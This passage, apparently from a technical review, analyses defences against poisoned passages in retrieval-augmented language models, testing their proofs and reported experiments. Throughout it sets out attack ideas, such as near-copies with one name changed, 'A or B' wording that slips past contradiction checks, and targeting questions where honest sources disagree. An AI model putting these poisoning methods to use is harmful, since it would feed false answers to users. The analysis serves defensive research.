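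PAD also falls as the subsets grow. With 12 passages and Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, it was 1.16 radians for subsets of three, 1.02 for four and 0.90 for five. Tan and colleagues attribute this to clean passages diluting the poisoned one. But much of the drop is arithmetic. Replacing one passage with another 60 degrees away moves the vector for a subset of three by 34 degrees and the vector for a subset of five by only 26 degrees, because the unchanged passages make up more of it. Over the same range, the number of poisoned passages that the majority condition allows falls from two to one, so someone who chose the subset size by PAD alone would pick the setting that tolerates fewer of them.

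PAD also doesn't reliably predict which attacks succeed, although Tan and colleagues recommend it for that purpose. On Natural Questions with Mistral-7B, CorruptRAG had the lowest PAD of the four attacks, 1.21 radians, and the highest ASR, 4 per cent. The blocker attack had the highest PAD, 1.43, and an ASR of 2 per cent. Across models, Vicuna-7B had the highest PAD and an ASR of at most 4 per cent, while Qwen3-8B had a PAD of around 1 and an ASR of up to 9 per cent. Most of these differences in ASR are small, but the claim requires ASR to rise with PAD, and in these comparisons it doesn't.

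The theorem limits how far the joined embeddings of the selected subset can move, but the generator receives their weighted average. The paper doesn't prove a limit for this average, though it probably moves little if the joined embeddings barely move.

### When a gap between the groups is not enough

The second premise is the one that should lead to a clean selection. Tan and colleagues assume there is a point z\* and a radius R_c such that more than half of the clean subsets lie within R_c of z\*, and every subset with a poisoned passage lies farther than R_c + Δ from z\*, for some margin Δ > 0. They add that if the margin were zero, no method based on geometry could guarantee a clean selection.

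A positive margin does not guarantee a clean selection either. Suppose each subset is a single passage, represented by one direction, with three clean passages at 0, 10 and 20 degrees and two poisoned ones at 21 and 22 degrees. Clean subsets are in the majority. All three lie within 10 degrees of the passage at 10 degrees, and both poisoned ones lie at least 11 degrees from it, so the assumption holds with a margin of, say, half a degree. But PRA-RAG's ball must contain three of the five passages. That requires a radius of 10 degrees around the clean passage at 10 degrees and only 1 degree around the poisoned passage at 21 degrees, so the rule selects a poisoned passage.

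The poisoned passages are selected because they lie close to each other and to one edge of the clean group. A margin of at least 2R_c would prevent this, provided that the clean group contains more than half of all subsets, not just half of the clean ones. Each subset in the clean group would then have a majority of all subsets within a distance of 2R_c, while a poisoned subset would need a larger radius to include even one member of the clean group. In the example, this margin would require the poisoned passages to lie more than 30 degrees from the centre of the clean group.

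Whether real passages are that far apart depends on the attacker, and none of the attacks in the paper's tests was tailored to the rule.

### From a small shift to a correct answer

Tan and colleagues do not prove the third premise. Their theorem compares the selection under attack with the selection without one, so a shift of zero means only that the attack changed nothing. If the passages selected without an attack lead to a wrong answer, the answer will still be wrong under attack.

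A small shift can also introduce a false claim. An attacker might copy a clean passage about the highest mountain and replace "Everest" with "Fuji". The two passages would have very similar embeddings, so R̂ would be small and the certified deviation would look very good. The certified deviation is smallest when the planted passage is hardest to detect. If the rule could not distinguish the copy from the clean passages at all, it would select the copy about three times in eight.

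A proof connecting embeddings with answers would need a limit on how much the generator's answer can change for a given change in its input. Such a limit would probably not be useful, because language models are sensitive to single names and numbers. RobustRAG avoids this problem because its guarantee applies to the language model's output itself, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge.

### ReliabilityRAG with a perfect and an imperfect classifier

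The guarantees for ReliabilityRAG cover which passages are kept, which is closer to what a user needs. Shen and colleagues first assume that the NLI model makes no mistakes, that clean passages never contradict each other, and that every poisoned passage contradicts every clean one. Under these assumptions, the method keeps exactly the clean passages if fewer than half of all the passages are poisoned.

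The proof starts from the K − ε clean passages, which form a consistent set with more than K/2 members. A consistent set that contains a poisoned passage can't contain any clean passage, so it has at most ε members, which is fewer than K/2. The largest consistent set is therefore the set of all clean passages. Unlike PRA-RAG's theorem, this result excludes all poisoned passages, and it also guarantees that no clean passage is lost.

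With an imperfect NLI model, the theorem allows at most a fifth of the passages to be poisoned. Let m be the number of clean passages, a the probability that the model finds a false contradiction between two clean answers, and b the probability that it misses a real one between a clean and a poisoned answer. Shen and colleagues require

a < μ/m and b < ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)em)

where e is 2.718, μ is a constant between 0 and ½, and δ is a constant between 0 and 1. The probability that the kept set contains a poisoned passage then shrinks exponentially as K grows.

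The proof shows that two kinds of failure are unlikely. In the first, false contradictions break up the clean set. Each one removes at most one passage from the largest clean set, and if a is below μ/m, there are very probably no more than μm of them, leaving a clean set of at least (1 − μ)m passages. In the second, a poisoned passage joins an equally large set. For this to happen, the model must miss the poisoned passage's contradiction with every clean passage in that set, and the chance of so many misses falls quickly as the set grows. The calculation assumes that the model's mistakes are independent, but an attacker who finds one wording that the model misjudges can use it against many clean answers at once.

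For ten passages with two poisoned, and μ = ¼, the conditions require a false contradiction rate below 3 per cent and a miss rate below about 23 per cent. The first limit tightens as the number of passages, K, grows, falling to 1.6 per cent for 20 passages with four poisoned. The guarantee becomes strong only when K is large, but a classifier with a fixed false contradiction rate exceeds the limit once K is large enough.

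The theorem also gives little assurance for the numbers of passages people use. When a is at its limit, the proof bounds the probability of the first kind of failure by exp(−μ(m − 1)/6). With μ = ¼, the bound is 75 per cent for eight clean passages and still 4 per cent for 80.

Shen and colleagues simulated small cases by generating 5,000 random contradiction graphs for each setting, with 10 or 20 passages, a false contradiction rate of 5 per cent and a miss rate of 20 or 40 per cent. These error rates are higher than the theorem permits, so the simulations cover cases that the proof does not. They conclude that poisoned passages seldom enter the largest set until they make up more than about three of the 10 passages or seven of the 20.

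That conclusion fits the lower miss rate better. Under the simulation's assumptions, with three poisoned passages among ten, the chance that at least one of the largest sets contains a poisoned passage is roughly 2 per cent if the model misses a fifth of contradictions and roughly 20 per cent if it misses two fifths.

The K in these theorems is often small because the method first discards passages that yield no answer. If three clean passages yield an answer, the theorem for a perfect classifier holds with up to two poisoned ones. The theorem for an imperfect classifier holds only if there are none, because one poisoned passage in four exceeds its limit of a fifth.

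### The guarantee for sampled groups

When ReliabilityRAG samples groups from fifty passages, its guarantee depends on how many of the groups are clean. Let η be the total sampling weight of the poisoned passages, m now the size of a group, and T the number of groups. As before, a group is clean with probability p = (1 − η)^m. If the final selection can tolerate poison in fewer than half the groups, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of failure to

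exp(−2T(p − ½)²)

Shen and colleagues give an example in which η is 0.1 and there are 20 groups of two passages. Each group is then clean with probability 0.81, and the inequality gives a chance of failure below 2.2 per cent. The exact probability that ten or more groups contain poison is lower, at about 0.2 per cent.

The example depends on two favourable assumptions. The first is the weight of 0.1, which is correct for the top-ranked passage only if all fifty passages pass the relevance filter. If only five pass, including a poisoned one at rank 1, its weight rises to 0.24, an average of only 57 per cent of groups are clean, and the bound on failure rises from 2.2 to 82 per cent. If only three pass, most groups contain poison and the theorem no longer applies.

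The second assumption is that the selection works even when almost half the groups contain poison. Shen and colleagues have proved this only for a perfect NLI model. For an imperfect one, their theorem allows poison in a fifth of the groups. The ½ in the formula then becomes 0.8, barely below 0.81, and the bound on the probability of failure is 99.6 per cent. So the two theorems for realistic conditions give no useful guarantee when combined at this setting, though the method may still work well.

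### Exact recovery in RAGSentinel

Quan and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, RAGSentinel keeps exactly half of the retrieved passages, rounded up, and that all of them are clean. They call this exact recovery, although the method still discards the remaining clean passages. The proof has three main assumptions:

1. Fewer than half the passages are poisoned.
2. After the method subtracts the average shift, the clean passages' shifts point in similar directions, and their own average is at least a distance r₀ from zero.
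3. Every poisoned shift differs from every clean one by at least some cosine distance.

The theorem adds conditions on how large these quantities must be. One of them is

r₀ > K/(K − 2ε) · D

where D is the distance between the two clean shifts that differ most. The right-hand side limits how far the poisoned passages can pull the geometric median away from the clean average.

This condition is much harder to satisfy than it looks. Once the method has subtracted the average, all K shifts sum to zero. If the average poisoned shift is a distance s from the average clean one, the clean average must then lie exactly (ε/K)s from zero. Since the clean average must be farther from zero than the right-hand side above, the condition becomes

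s > K² / (ε(K − 2ε)) · D

With ten passages, the factor in front of D is 12.5 for one or four poisoned passages and 8.3 for two or three. The poisoned passages must therefore be, on average, at least eight times as far from the clean ones as the two most different clean passages are from each other. The method also shortens unusually long shifts before it subtracts the average, so a gap that wide is possible only if the clean shifts are nearly identical. Ten web pages on one question would rarely meet this condition.

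Quan and colleagues say that the separation they assume need not hold for every false passage, and that it describes when they expect the filter to succeed. In their experiments, the filter also succeeded in many cases that probably fall far outside those conditions. The theorem can't explain those successes, and an operator can't use it to certify an individual answer, because checking the conditions requires knowing which passages are poisoned.

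For RADAR, Chen and colleagues prove only that the minimum cut is exact, not that the passages it keeps are clean.

### Answers worded to avoid contradiction

An adaptive attacker can target these premises. Shen and colleagues tested such an attack on their own NLI step, using Mistral-7B, fifty passages from RealtimeQA and one planted instruction. If the true answer is A and the attacker wants B, the planted passage leads to the answer "A or B", which the NLI model rarely classifies as contradicting A.

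| Rank of planted passage | Kept, ordinary attack | Kept, "A or B" | Accuracy, ordinary attack | Accuracy, "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.4% | 72.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| 25 | 12.3% | 12.6% | 69.0% | 70.6% |
| 50 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 71.8% | 71.2% |

The wording got the planted passage past the filter more often when the passage ranked first, but accuracy did not fall. When the generator read "A or B" beside passages that supported A, it usually answered A. The new attack was also weaker than the ordinary one against a system with no defence. With the planted passage ranked last, accuracy was 33 per cent under the new attack and 9 per cent under the ordinary one.

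Passing the filter thus made the false claim less harmful, but this was only one wording. Shen and colleagues concede that their proof doesn't cover a passage that leads the model to answer A when read alone and B when read with others. They consider this attack less practical because the passage must eventually diverge from the clean ones, which would expose it to contradiction checks. But the NLI model checks only the answer the model gives from each passage alone, which would be A.

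In a test with ten passages, the same team reversed 30 per cent of the NLI model's verdicts at random. Accuracy on RealtimeQA was between 62 and 64 per cent, whether the attack was at the first, fifth or last rank. A 30 per cent error rate is far above what the theorem permits. But random errors do less harm than errors an attacker chooses, because they also separate poisoned passages from each other.

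### Attacks at the top rank

ReliabilityRAG gives more weight to high-ranked passages, so it is weakest when the attacker's passage is ranked first. The table shows its accuracy with fifty passages and one planted instruction.

| | No attack | Rank 1 | Rank 25 | Rank 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, Mistral-7B | 72.0% | 54.0% | 68.0% | 72.0% |
| Natural Questions, Mistral-7B | 62.8% | 51.6% | 59.0% | 60.0% |
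| TriviaQA, Mistral-7B | 68.6% | 48.4% | 62.4% | 67.4% |
| RealtimeQA, GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 69.0% | 79.0% | 77.0% |
| Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 68.6% | 60.8% | 67.4% | 68.6% |
| TriviaQA, GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 59.2% | 73.8% | 75.6% |

An attack at rank 1 lowered accuracy by between 8 and 20 points, and one at rank 25 lowered it by at most about 6. With Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, the attack success rate fell from about 22 per cent at rank 1 to 1 per cent at rank 50. The rate at rank 1 was higher than for RobustRAG or Astute RAG, neither of which uses rank. Shen and colleagues regard this as an unavoidable result of trusting the first passage more.

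### Several poisoned passages at once

The evidence on multiple planted passages is more limited. Shen and colleagues compared ReliabilityRAG with RobustRAG on up to four planted instructions among ten passages and up to twenty among fifty. On RealtimeQA, with four planted instructions among ten passages, ReliabilityRAG's accuracy was about 52 per cent and RobustRAG's was about 26 per cent.

The test favoured the method in two ways. The planted passages always took the lowest ranks, which ReliabilityRAG treats as least reliable. And before the test, the researchers replaced every clean passage that lacked the true answer with a paraphrase of one that contained it, to separate the effect of the attack from that of irrelevant passages. All the clean passages therefore agreed, as the theorems require. The four planted passages were still fewer than half of the ten, so with a perfect NLI model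 the method would have removed them all. Its accuracy was 52 per cent, well below the 70 per cent it reached on the original passages with no attack, which suggests that the real model missed many contradictions.

With two planted passages among ten, RAGSentinel kept the ASR below 14 per cent and accuracy above 56 per cent on all three question sets. When the two came from different attacks, the ASR stayed below 12 per cent, while an undefended system's reached 80 per cent in one case. When RAGSentinel failed against four planted passages, clean passages were still in the majority, so one of the theorem's other conditions must not have held.

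PRA-RAG tests more than three planted passages only in its runs with four among twenty. Planting two passages among the default eight is the smallest attack that breaks PRA-RAG's majority condition, but no published test covers it.

### Attackers who know the geometry

Quan and colleagues tested three attackers who know how RAGSentinel works. Each starts from several PoisonedRAG passages and chooses one that should evade a particular step. The first chooses a passage whose shift lies close to the geometric median. The second chooses one whose shift is short enough that the method doesn't reduce it. The third looks for one that barely affects the dimensions the method examines.

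According to the paper, these attacks raised the ASR on HotpotQA from 8 to at most 11 per cent. The increase is hard to interpret because the 8 per cent baseline matches none of the main results for PoisonedRAG on HotpotQA, which are 6, 9 and 11 per cent for the three generators. The increase is also at most three questions, since each set has 100.

The more serious limitation is that these attackers could not run the surrogate encoder, so they had to guess what shifts their passages would cause. The default encoder, BGE-M3, is open, so an attacker who guessed that a system used it could privately test thousands of passages and plant those closest to the likely consensus. Quan and colleagues list an attacker with direct access to the encoder as an open problem. None of their three attackers planted a coordinated group of passages either.

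PRA-RAG has not been tested in this way. The closest test used Adversarial Decoding, an attack that builds a passage token by token so that it reads fluently and still ranks highly. Its ASR was between 0 and 8 per cent against PRA-RAG across six generators and three question sets, and between 4 and 9 per cent against RAGSentinel with three generators. Fluency helps an attacker evade filters that detect odd wording, but neither of these defences examines wording. PRA-RAG's average certified deviation on Natural Questions with Mistral-7B was 1.30 radians for the fluent passages and 1.23 for those of PoisonedRAG, so the fluent ones probably lay no closer to the clean passages. A harder test would use a copy of a clean passage with one name changed, which an attacker could also write more easily.

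## When the chosen subset does not give the best answer

Retrieved passages can be false, outdated or irrelevant even if nobody planted them. The guarantees for robust subsets cover only planted passages, so a rule that follows the majority can meet every condition of its proof and still lead to a wrong answer, even when there is no attack.

### The same passages with the labels exchanged

In the earlier five-passage example, passages 1 to 4 pointed in directions between 0 and 10 degrees, passage 5 pointed at 60 degrees, and PRA-RAG kept passages 2 and 3. Suppose the question is who runs a certain company, and passages 1 to 4 name Adams while passage 5 names Baker. In one case, Adams runs the company and an attacker planted passage 5. In the other, Baker took over last week, and only passage 5 is up to date.

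The texts and their embeddings are the same in both cases, so PRA-RAG keeps passages 2 and 3 both times. This is right when passage 5 is planted and wrong when it is news.

PRA-RAG can make the wrong choice even when all its assumptions hold. In the second case, no passages are poisoned, so every subset is clean and poisoning has no effect on the selection. An honest majority means that attackers wrote fewer than half of the passages, but most of the passages can still be false.

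The four copies of one news report posed the same problem for rules based on embeddings, but the argument applies to any rule that depends only on how the passages relate to each other. Let r(X) be the passages that a rule keeps from the set X. If Adams is the right answer, r(X) should contain at least one of passages 1 to 4 and leave out passage 5. If Baker is right, r(X) should contain only passage 5. No r(X) meets both requirements.

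Choosing at random doesn't help. If a rule sides with the majority with probability p, and the majority is right in a share a of all questions with this pattern, the rule succeeds at a rate of

ap + (1 − a)(1 − p)

This never exceeds the larger of a and 1 − a. Such a rule does best by always siding with the majority or always siding with the minority, whichever is right more often.

ReliabilityRAG, RADAR and RAGSentinel compare answers or hidden states instead of PRA-RAG's embeddings, but the answers and hidden states are also the same in both cases. GuardRAG makes the opposite choice, and if it removed the tight group, it would be right about Baker and wrong about Adams. With these exact directions, though, it would drop only passages 2, 3 and 4 as near-duplicates, because each has a cosine similarity above 0.98 to passage 1. The generator would then receive passages 1 and 5, and in both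 cases it would have to choose between the right name and the wrong one with one passage for each.

Tan and colleagues say that heavy poisoning would make it hard even for a person to answer correctly from the retrieved passages. The same is true when most of the passages are merely old.

### Rank, provenance and the model's memory

A rule can succeed in both cases only if it uses information that differs between them. The retriever's ranking might differ, if it put last week's news first and a planted page last. But ReliabilityRAG uses rank only to break ties between equally large consistent sets, so it would choose the four older pages even if the news ranked first.

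Shen and colleagues suggest a variant that gives each passage a weight and finds the consistent set with the largest total weight. In the weights they use for sampling, each passage has 0.9 times the weight of the one ranked above it. If the first of eight passages has a weight of 1, the seventh has 0.53 and the eighth 0.48, for a total of 1.01. A set containing only the top-ranked passage would therefore lose to a set of the bottom two. Weights that fell more steeply with rank would prevent this, but an attacker who reached the top rank would then control the answer.

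In RADAR, a high rank helps a passage that disagrees with all the others even less, because the least central passage has a centrality of zero and so gains nothing from ranking first.

Provenance is more promising. For company documents, Shen and colleagues mention the date of the last update and how often people open the file as possible signs of reliability. A date would distinguish the two cases about Adams and Baker if it came from the system's own record of when it first fetched each page. A date in the passage itself is poor evidence, because CorruptRAG already presents its false claims as the latest findings. Dates help only when the passages disagree because something has changed, so the newest page about the longest river is not necessarily the best one.

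The generator's memory can also break the symmetry if the answer was in its training data. Astute RAG relies on this memory, and Shen and colleagues tested it with ten passages per question and no attack. With GPT-4o-mini, it was 17 points less accurate than an undefended system on RealtimeQA, a set of news questions, and about 8 points less accurate on Natural Questions. With Mistral-7B, it was 21 points less accurate on RealtimeQA but no less accurate on Natural Questions. Larger losses on RealtimeQA would be expected if memory is unreliable for news. With Llama3.2-3B, however, Astute RAG was slightly more accurate than the undefended system on both sets, so the effect depends on the model as well as the question.

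### When repetition is evidence for an answer

The usual defence of majority rules is that people repeat true answers more often than false ones. How much this is worth depends on how reliable the passages are. Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely in advance, and each passage independently gives the right one with probability p. If four passages support one answer and one supports the other, the odds that the four are right are

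(p / (1 − p))³

When p is 0.7, the majority is right 93 per cent of the time. When p is 0.5, the votes contain no information, and when p is 0.4, the majority is right only 23 per cent of the time.

For a settled fact such as the name of the highest mountain, p is probably well above one half. For the name of a company's chief executive just after a change, p may be close to zero. The same four-to-one split is then strong evidence for the majority's answer to the first question and against it for the second, but a rule that uses only agreement treats both questions alike.

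When a question has more than two possible answers and the passages' errors are independent, the majority answer is more likely to be right, because the errors are spread over many wrong answers while the correct passages all agree. But many passages can share the same outdated answer or popular misconception, and pages that copy from one another don't have independent errors either.

### How many passages contain the answer

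The right answer can lack majority support because most passages don't address the question. Shen and colleagues measured the share of passages that contain the true answer word for word. Their results correspond to an average of 2.1 passages out of eight for RealtimeQA, 2.5 for Natural Questions and 1.5 for TriviaQA.

These figures are based on snippets from Google's results page, which often cut a sentence off before the important part, so the full pages would probably contain the answer more often. Exact matching also misses answers that are worded differently, and it counts passages that contain the right year for an unrelated reason. The averages still suggest that a typical question has only a few passages to spare.

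If a system with eight passages kept three at random, these would be its chances of keeping the answer:

| Passages with the answer | None kept | At least one kept | At least two kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 37.5% | – |
| 2 | 35.7% | 64.3% | 10.7% |
| 3 | 17.9% | 82.1% | 28.6% |
| 4 | 7.1% | 92.9% | 50.0% |

PRA-RAG doesn't choose at random, so the table is only a baseline. It does better than chance when the passages with the answer are near the centre of the retrieved set, and worse when they are at its edge. In the five-passage example, a random choice of two would keep passage 5 40 per cent of the time, but PRA-RAG never keeps it.

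ReliabilityRAG and RADAR avoid much of this loss because they first discard passages that yield no answer, but PRA-RAG and RAGSentinel have no such step. Shen and colleagues note that a reranker's relevance score or a small classifier could do this filtering without relying on the language model.

The step removes passages that have nothing to say, but not clean passages that give a wrong answer. Among those that remain, let a be the number with the right answer, w the number of clean ones with a wrong answer, and ε the number of planted ones. In the worst case, the clean mistakes agree with the attacker. Even with a perfect NLI model, ReliabilityRAG then keeps the right passages only if

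a > w + ε

or if the two sides tie and rank favours the right one. An honest majority guarantees only that a + w > ε. The two conditions coincide when w is zero, which is in effect what the theorem assumes, since it requires that clean passages never contradict each other.

In TriviaQA, 19 per cent of the passages contain the right answer, so with ten passages a averages about 1.9, and two planted passages would be enough to match the right ones. Shen and colleagues counted the passages with the right answer but not those with a rival one, so their data don't show how often w alone is large enough to decide the answer.

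### One passage holds the answer

Chen and colleagues describe how RADAR failed on the question "Who won the FIFA Men's World Cup?" for 2015 and 2016. The answers in their data are Barcelona and Real Madrid, which won the Club World Cup in those years. The question seems to be about the tournament for national teams, which did not take place in either year. This mismatch may explain why the search found only one informative page each time.

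In 2015 that page ranked first, and the test attack targeted the first rank. The attack apparently replaced the only passage that contained the right answer, so no selection rule could have recovered it. In 2016 the planted page ranked first and the informative page second, so the right answer was still available, but RADAR dropped the informative page and kept an outdated answer from its memory.

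Any rule based on agreement has difficulty choosing between one right passage and one planted passage. ReliabilityRAG would choose by rank, which here favours the attacker. RADAR's published formulas hardly cover this case, because two passages always have the same centrality. Rescaling therefore sets both to zero, and the formula for the gain from dropping a passage then divides zero by zero. The result must depend on how the code handles this and on the previous answer.

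GuardRAG can also lose the only useful passage, although it removes few clean ones on average. With five PoisonedRAG passages among ten, *GuardRAG* reports that the filter removed 3 per cent of the clean passages on HotpotQA, 6 per cent on Natural Questions and 10 per cent on MS MARCO. The losses probably aren't random, so a question with only one good passage may lose it more often than these rates suggest. The filter removes clean passages that fall into the same cluster as the planted ones, and a passage that answers the question is more likely to resemble those than a passage on a side issue is. In the earlier example of Macungie, Pennsylvania, all four passages that named the right county were removed together.

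### Two passages must be combined

Suppose a user asks what year the architect of the Sydney Opera House was born. One passage says that Jørn Utzon designed the building. Another, about Utzon's childhood in Denmark, gives his year of birth as 1918 but doesn't mention the opera house. The generator needs both passages, unless it can supply one of the facts from its training.

With eight passages and subsets of three, six of the 56 subsets contain a given pair, so a random choice would keep both passages 10.7 per cent of the time. PRA-RAG would probably do worse, because most of the retrieved passages would be about the building, making the one about a Danish childhood an outlier. HotpotQA consists of questions like this one.

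ReliabilityRAG has a different problem. It is meant to let the generator combine facts from several passages, but it first asks the model to answer from each passage alone. The passage about the building gives no year of birth, and the passage about the childhood does not indicate that this person designed the opera house. A model that follows the instruction to use only the passage would reply "I don't know" to both, and the system would discard them before building the contradiction graph. If no other passage answered the question, the published algorithm would send the generator the question with no passages at all.

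The sampled version for fifty passages answers from random pairs, so it could draw both passages in the same pair. If they ranked first and second, the chance that at least one of 20 pairs contained both would be about 31 per cent. But a filter that tests each passage separately would have removed them before sampling.

A system could instead split the question in two, asking first who designed the building and then when that person was born, and retrieve and select passages for each part separately. Each part then needs only a single passage. Splitting the question requires a second round of retrieval and selection, however, and if the first answer is wrong, the second search will be about the wrong person.

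### The answer has changed

Chen and colleagues built a benchmark for answers that change over time. It contains 500 questions, each asked for several years. For each year, they collected the top fifty pages from Google and had DeepSeek write a false answer and a false passage to support it. The right answer to "Who is the President of the United States?", for example, is Barack Obama in 2015 and Donald Trump in 2018. The answer changes at least once for 78 per cent of the questions, and it differs between 68 per cent of pairs of adjacent years.

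The other defences have no memory of earlier rounds, so Chen and colleagues supplied one in two ways, either by placing the new passages in front of all the earlier ones or by adding only the previous answer to the prompt. The table gives accuracy with DeepSeek as the generator. RADAR has its own memory, so its results without an attack are the same in both columns.

| | No attack, earlier passages kept | No attack, previous answer added | Instruction planted at rank 1, previous answer added |
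|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 70.8% | 70.7% | 37.7% |
| InstructRAG | 73.4% | 83.1% | 57.4% |
| Astute RAG | 73.5% | 64.2% | 60.1% |
| RobustRAG | 67.5% | 59.9% | 53.5% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 70.6% | 72.6% | 50.7% |
| RADAR | 74.0% | 74.0% | 63.6% |

When the prompt included the previous answer and there was no attack, InstructRAG, whose generator reads all the passages, was 9 points more accurate than RADAR. The gap was 11 points with GPT-4o as the generator. Under attack, InstructRAG lost 26 points and RADAR lost 10. On these questions, selecting a subset reduced the accuracy lost to attacks but gave worse answers in normal use.

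With no attack, the version of RADAR without memory answered only 54 per cent of the questions correctly, about 17 points below an undefended system that had the previous answer. The version with memory answered 74 per cent correctly, an improvement that Chen and colleagues credit to its design.

The memory itself is unlikely to account for such a large gain. If the answer changes between 68 per cent of adjacent pairs of years, the previous answer is usually wrong, and the best the system can do is discard it.

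A difference in the final step may explain more. Only the version with memory replaces the passages with short answers after the first round, and its prompt forbids the generator to correct those answers, even if they seem outdated. The question doesn't state the year, so a model given pages from 2015 may instead answer with the president it learned about in training. The stricter prompt would prevent this. Running the version without memory with the same prompt would show how much of the 20 points comes from the memory.

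The benchmark probably also understates the danger of an outdated majority. Chen and colleagues collected the pages long after the years they cover. Their examples for 2015 include a page from the archived Obama White House website, which went online only after he left office. The pages for each year seem to be mostly about that year, so most of them would support its answer. In a real collection, the first weeks after a change are the hardest because years of old pages outnumber the few new ones. The version of the test that keeps earlier passages is closer to this. By the third round it holds two old passages for every new one, but the new ones always come first, which a real retriever wouldn't guarantee.

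An operator could measure how slowly a rule adapts by taking questions whose answers changed on a known date, adding the new pages to an old collection one at a time, and counting how many the rule needs before its answer changes. For a rule that follows a strict majority, that number grows with the number of old pages in the retrieved set. The protection against planted passages and the delay in accepting news have the same cause, so an operator can't reduce the delay without weakening the protection unless the rule also uses dates or sources.

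### The question has several right answers

Maria Ressa and Dmitry Muratov shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. When Chen and colleagues asked RADAR who had won it, many of the retrieved pages described the winners unclearly, and the model drew only Ressa's name from some of them. So the system's final answer was incomplete, which can happen even when none of the pages is false.

The partial answers agree strongly with each other but only weakly with the full answer, because RADAR gives a low agreement score when entailment runs in only one direction. Chen and colleagues explain that the partial answers therefore became central and displaced the full answer.

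The published energy function suggests that this may be only part of the explanation. Suppose the system keeps six partial answers, each with an agreement score of 0.31 with the full one. Dropping the full answer then adds a penalty of 6 × 0.31 = 1.86, while the gain can't exceed 1, so the cut should keep it. But in later rounds, the final prompt's instruction to give the "most consistent and main conclusion" favours the name that appears in every answer over the one that appears in a few. A prompt for every compatible answer might have produced both names.

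ReliabilityRAG may do better here, because an incomplete answer doesn't contradict a complete one. If the NLI model labels the two answers as compatible, ReliabilityRAG keeps all the passages, and the generator can find Muratov in the full text.

Answers that exclude each other are harder to handle. In the earlier example of the longest river, ReliabilityRAG keeps the six passages that name the Nile and drops the four that name the Amazon. Its rule favours the side with more passages and uses rank only to break ties between equally large sides, although Shen and colleagues write that for questions with several valid viewpoints, the method would favour the one with the highest-ranked passages.

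As a remedy, they also suggest that future work look for several consistent sets of highly ranked passages instead of one. The system could then summarise each view or ask the user what they meant. For the Nile and the Amazon, it would have to look beyond the largest set, since the two sides aren't the same size.

The remedy makes the system less secure, because four planted passages that agree with each other look just like an honest minority view. The system would then present the attacker's claim as one side of a dispute. This is better than presenting it as the only answer, and the user learns that the sources disagree. But an attack that would otherwise have failed would partly succeed, and it would fully succeed if the attacker only wanted to create doubt.

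### A long answer needs varied sources

Suppose a user asks for a short account of Marie Curie's life. A good answer would cover her youth in Warsaw, her research in Paris, her Nobel Prizes and her mobile X-ray units in the First World War. If there are eight passages, two on each of these subjects, no subset of three can cover all four. A random choice of three would cover 2.6 subjects on average. A rule that prefers similar passages would tend to cover fewer, because two passages on the same subject resemble each other more than two on different subjects.

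RAGSentinel would keep five of ten passages, which leaves more room, but it also tends to select passages that affect the encoder in similar ways. The passage on the X-ray units may be accurate but far from the consensus because no other passage covers the war.

Rules based on contradiction suit such questions better. Passages about Warsaw and Paris have little in common, but they don't contradict each other, so ReliabilityRAG and RADAR can keep both. In RADAR, when no answers conflict, the gain from dropping each passage is zero, and keeping them all gives the lowest possible energy, zero. Only RADAR's final check on the similarity of the answers could then exclude an unusual one.

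These rules have difficulty with long passages because the NLI model returns a single label for each pair, however many claims the passages make. If two biographies disagree about one date, the model may label them as contradictory, and ReliabilityRAG can then keep only one of them, losing everything else in the other. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that NLI models are mostly trained on pairs of sentences and may perform poorly on texts of several paragraphs. Checking the passages claim by claim would let a system drop the disputed date and keep the rest, but it would take many more comparisons. Ten passages make 45 pairs, whereas if each contains five claims, there are 1,125 pairs of claims from different passages.

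### Most clean passages share an error

Many popular pages describe Viking warriors in horned helmets, but archaeologists have found no evidence that they wore them. Suppose a user asks whether Vikings wore horned helmets in battle, and five of the eight retrieved passages lead to the answer "yes" while the other three, from museums, lead to "no". With a perfect NLI model and no attack, ReliabilityRAG works as designed when it keeps the five and drops the three. RADAR, also working as designed, would probably do the same if the five agreed as strongly as the three.

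A large model's training data probably included text explaining that the horned helmets are a myth, so the model might correct the mistake from memory. It can't correct an error in a local history or a repair manual that few people have written about. Trusting museums more than other sites would also help, but an operator would have to decide in advance which sources to trust more on which subjects.

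Shared errors also reduce the number of passages an attacker has to plant. Defenders assume an honest majority partly because planting most of the passages for a question takes so much effort, but an attacker needs that many only when all the clean passages support the right answer. If four clean passages support the correct answer, "no", and three support "yes", one planted passage supporting "yes" produces a tie, which ReliabilityRAG settles by rank, and a second gives "yes" a majority. An attacker can therefore look for questions on which honest sources disagree and plant only enough passages to overcome the difference.

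## How much accuracy is lost and how much protection is gained

Only experiments can show how often choosing a robust subset deprives the user of a correct answer. For PRA-RAG, the main evidence comes from Tan and colleagues, who ran two small open generators, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, with and without the defence. They tested unattacked questions, then questions with one PoisonedRAG passage among the eight retrieved. Each cell of the table gives the percentage for the undefended system first, then for PRA-RAG.

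| Generator | Questions | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Natural Questions | 61 → 60 | 26 → 62 | 46 → 1 |
| Mistral-7B | MS MARCO | 58 → 57 | 33 → 63 | 18 → 1 |
| Mistral-7B | HotpotQA | 55 → 49 | 17 → 37 | 48 → 3 |
| Vicuna-7B | Natural Questions | 67 → 53 | 31 → 49 | 45 → 1 |
| Vicuna-7B | MS MARCO | 73 → 63 | 35 → 68 | 33 → 1 |
| Vicuna-7B | HotpotQA | 55 → 50 | 23 → 49 | 43 → 0 |

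In all six cases, the attack almost never succeeds against PRA-RAG, and accuracy under attack rises by 18 to 36 points.

The loss in clean accuracy varies much more. It is one point for Mistral-7B on two of the question sets and 14 points for Vicuna-7B on Natural Questions, and it averages about six points. Tan and colleagues' description of clean accuracy as "largely unaffected" is fair for Mistral-7B on Natural Questions and MS MARCO, but Vicuna-7B gave a fifth fewer correct answers on Natural Questions and a seventh fewer on MS MARCO.

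Most of Vicuna's loss comes from reading only three of the eight passages, and little of it comes from averaging their embeddings. When Vicuna was given the text of the same three passages instead of the averaged embeddings, it scored 54 per cent on unattacked Natural Questions, so using fewer passages accounts for 13 of the 14 points lost. On MS MARCO it scored 65 per cent, so using fewer passages accounts for eight of the ten points lost.

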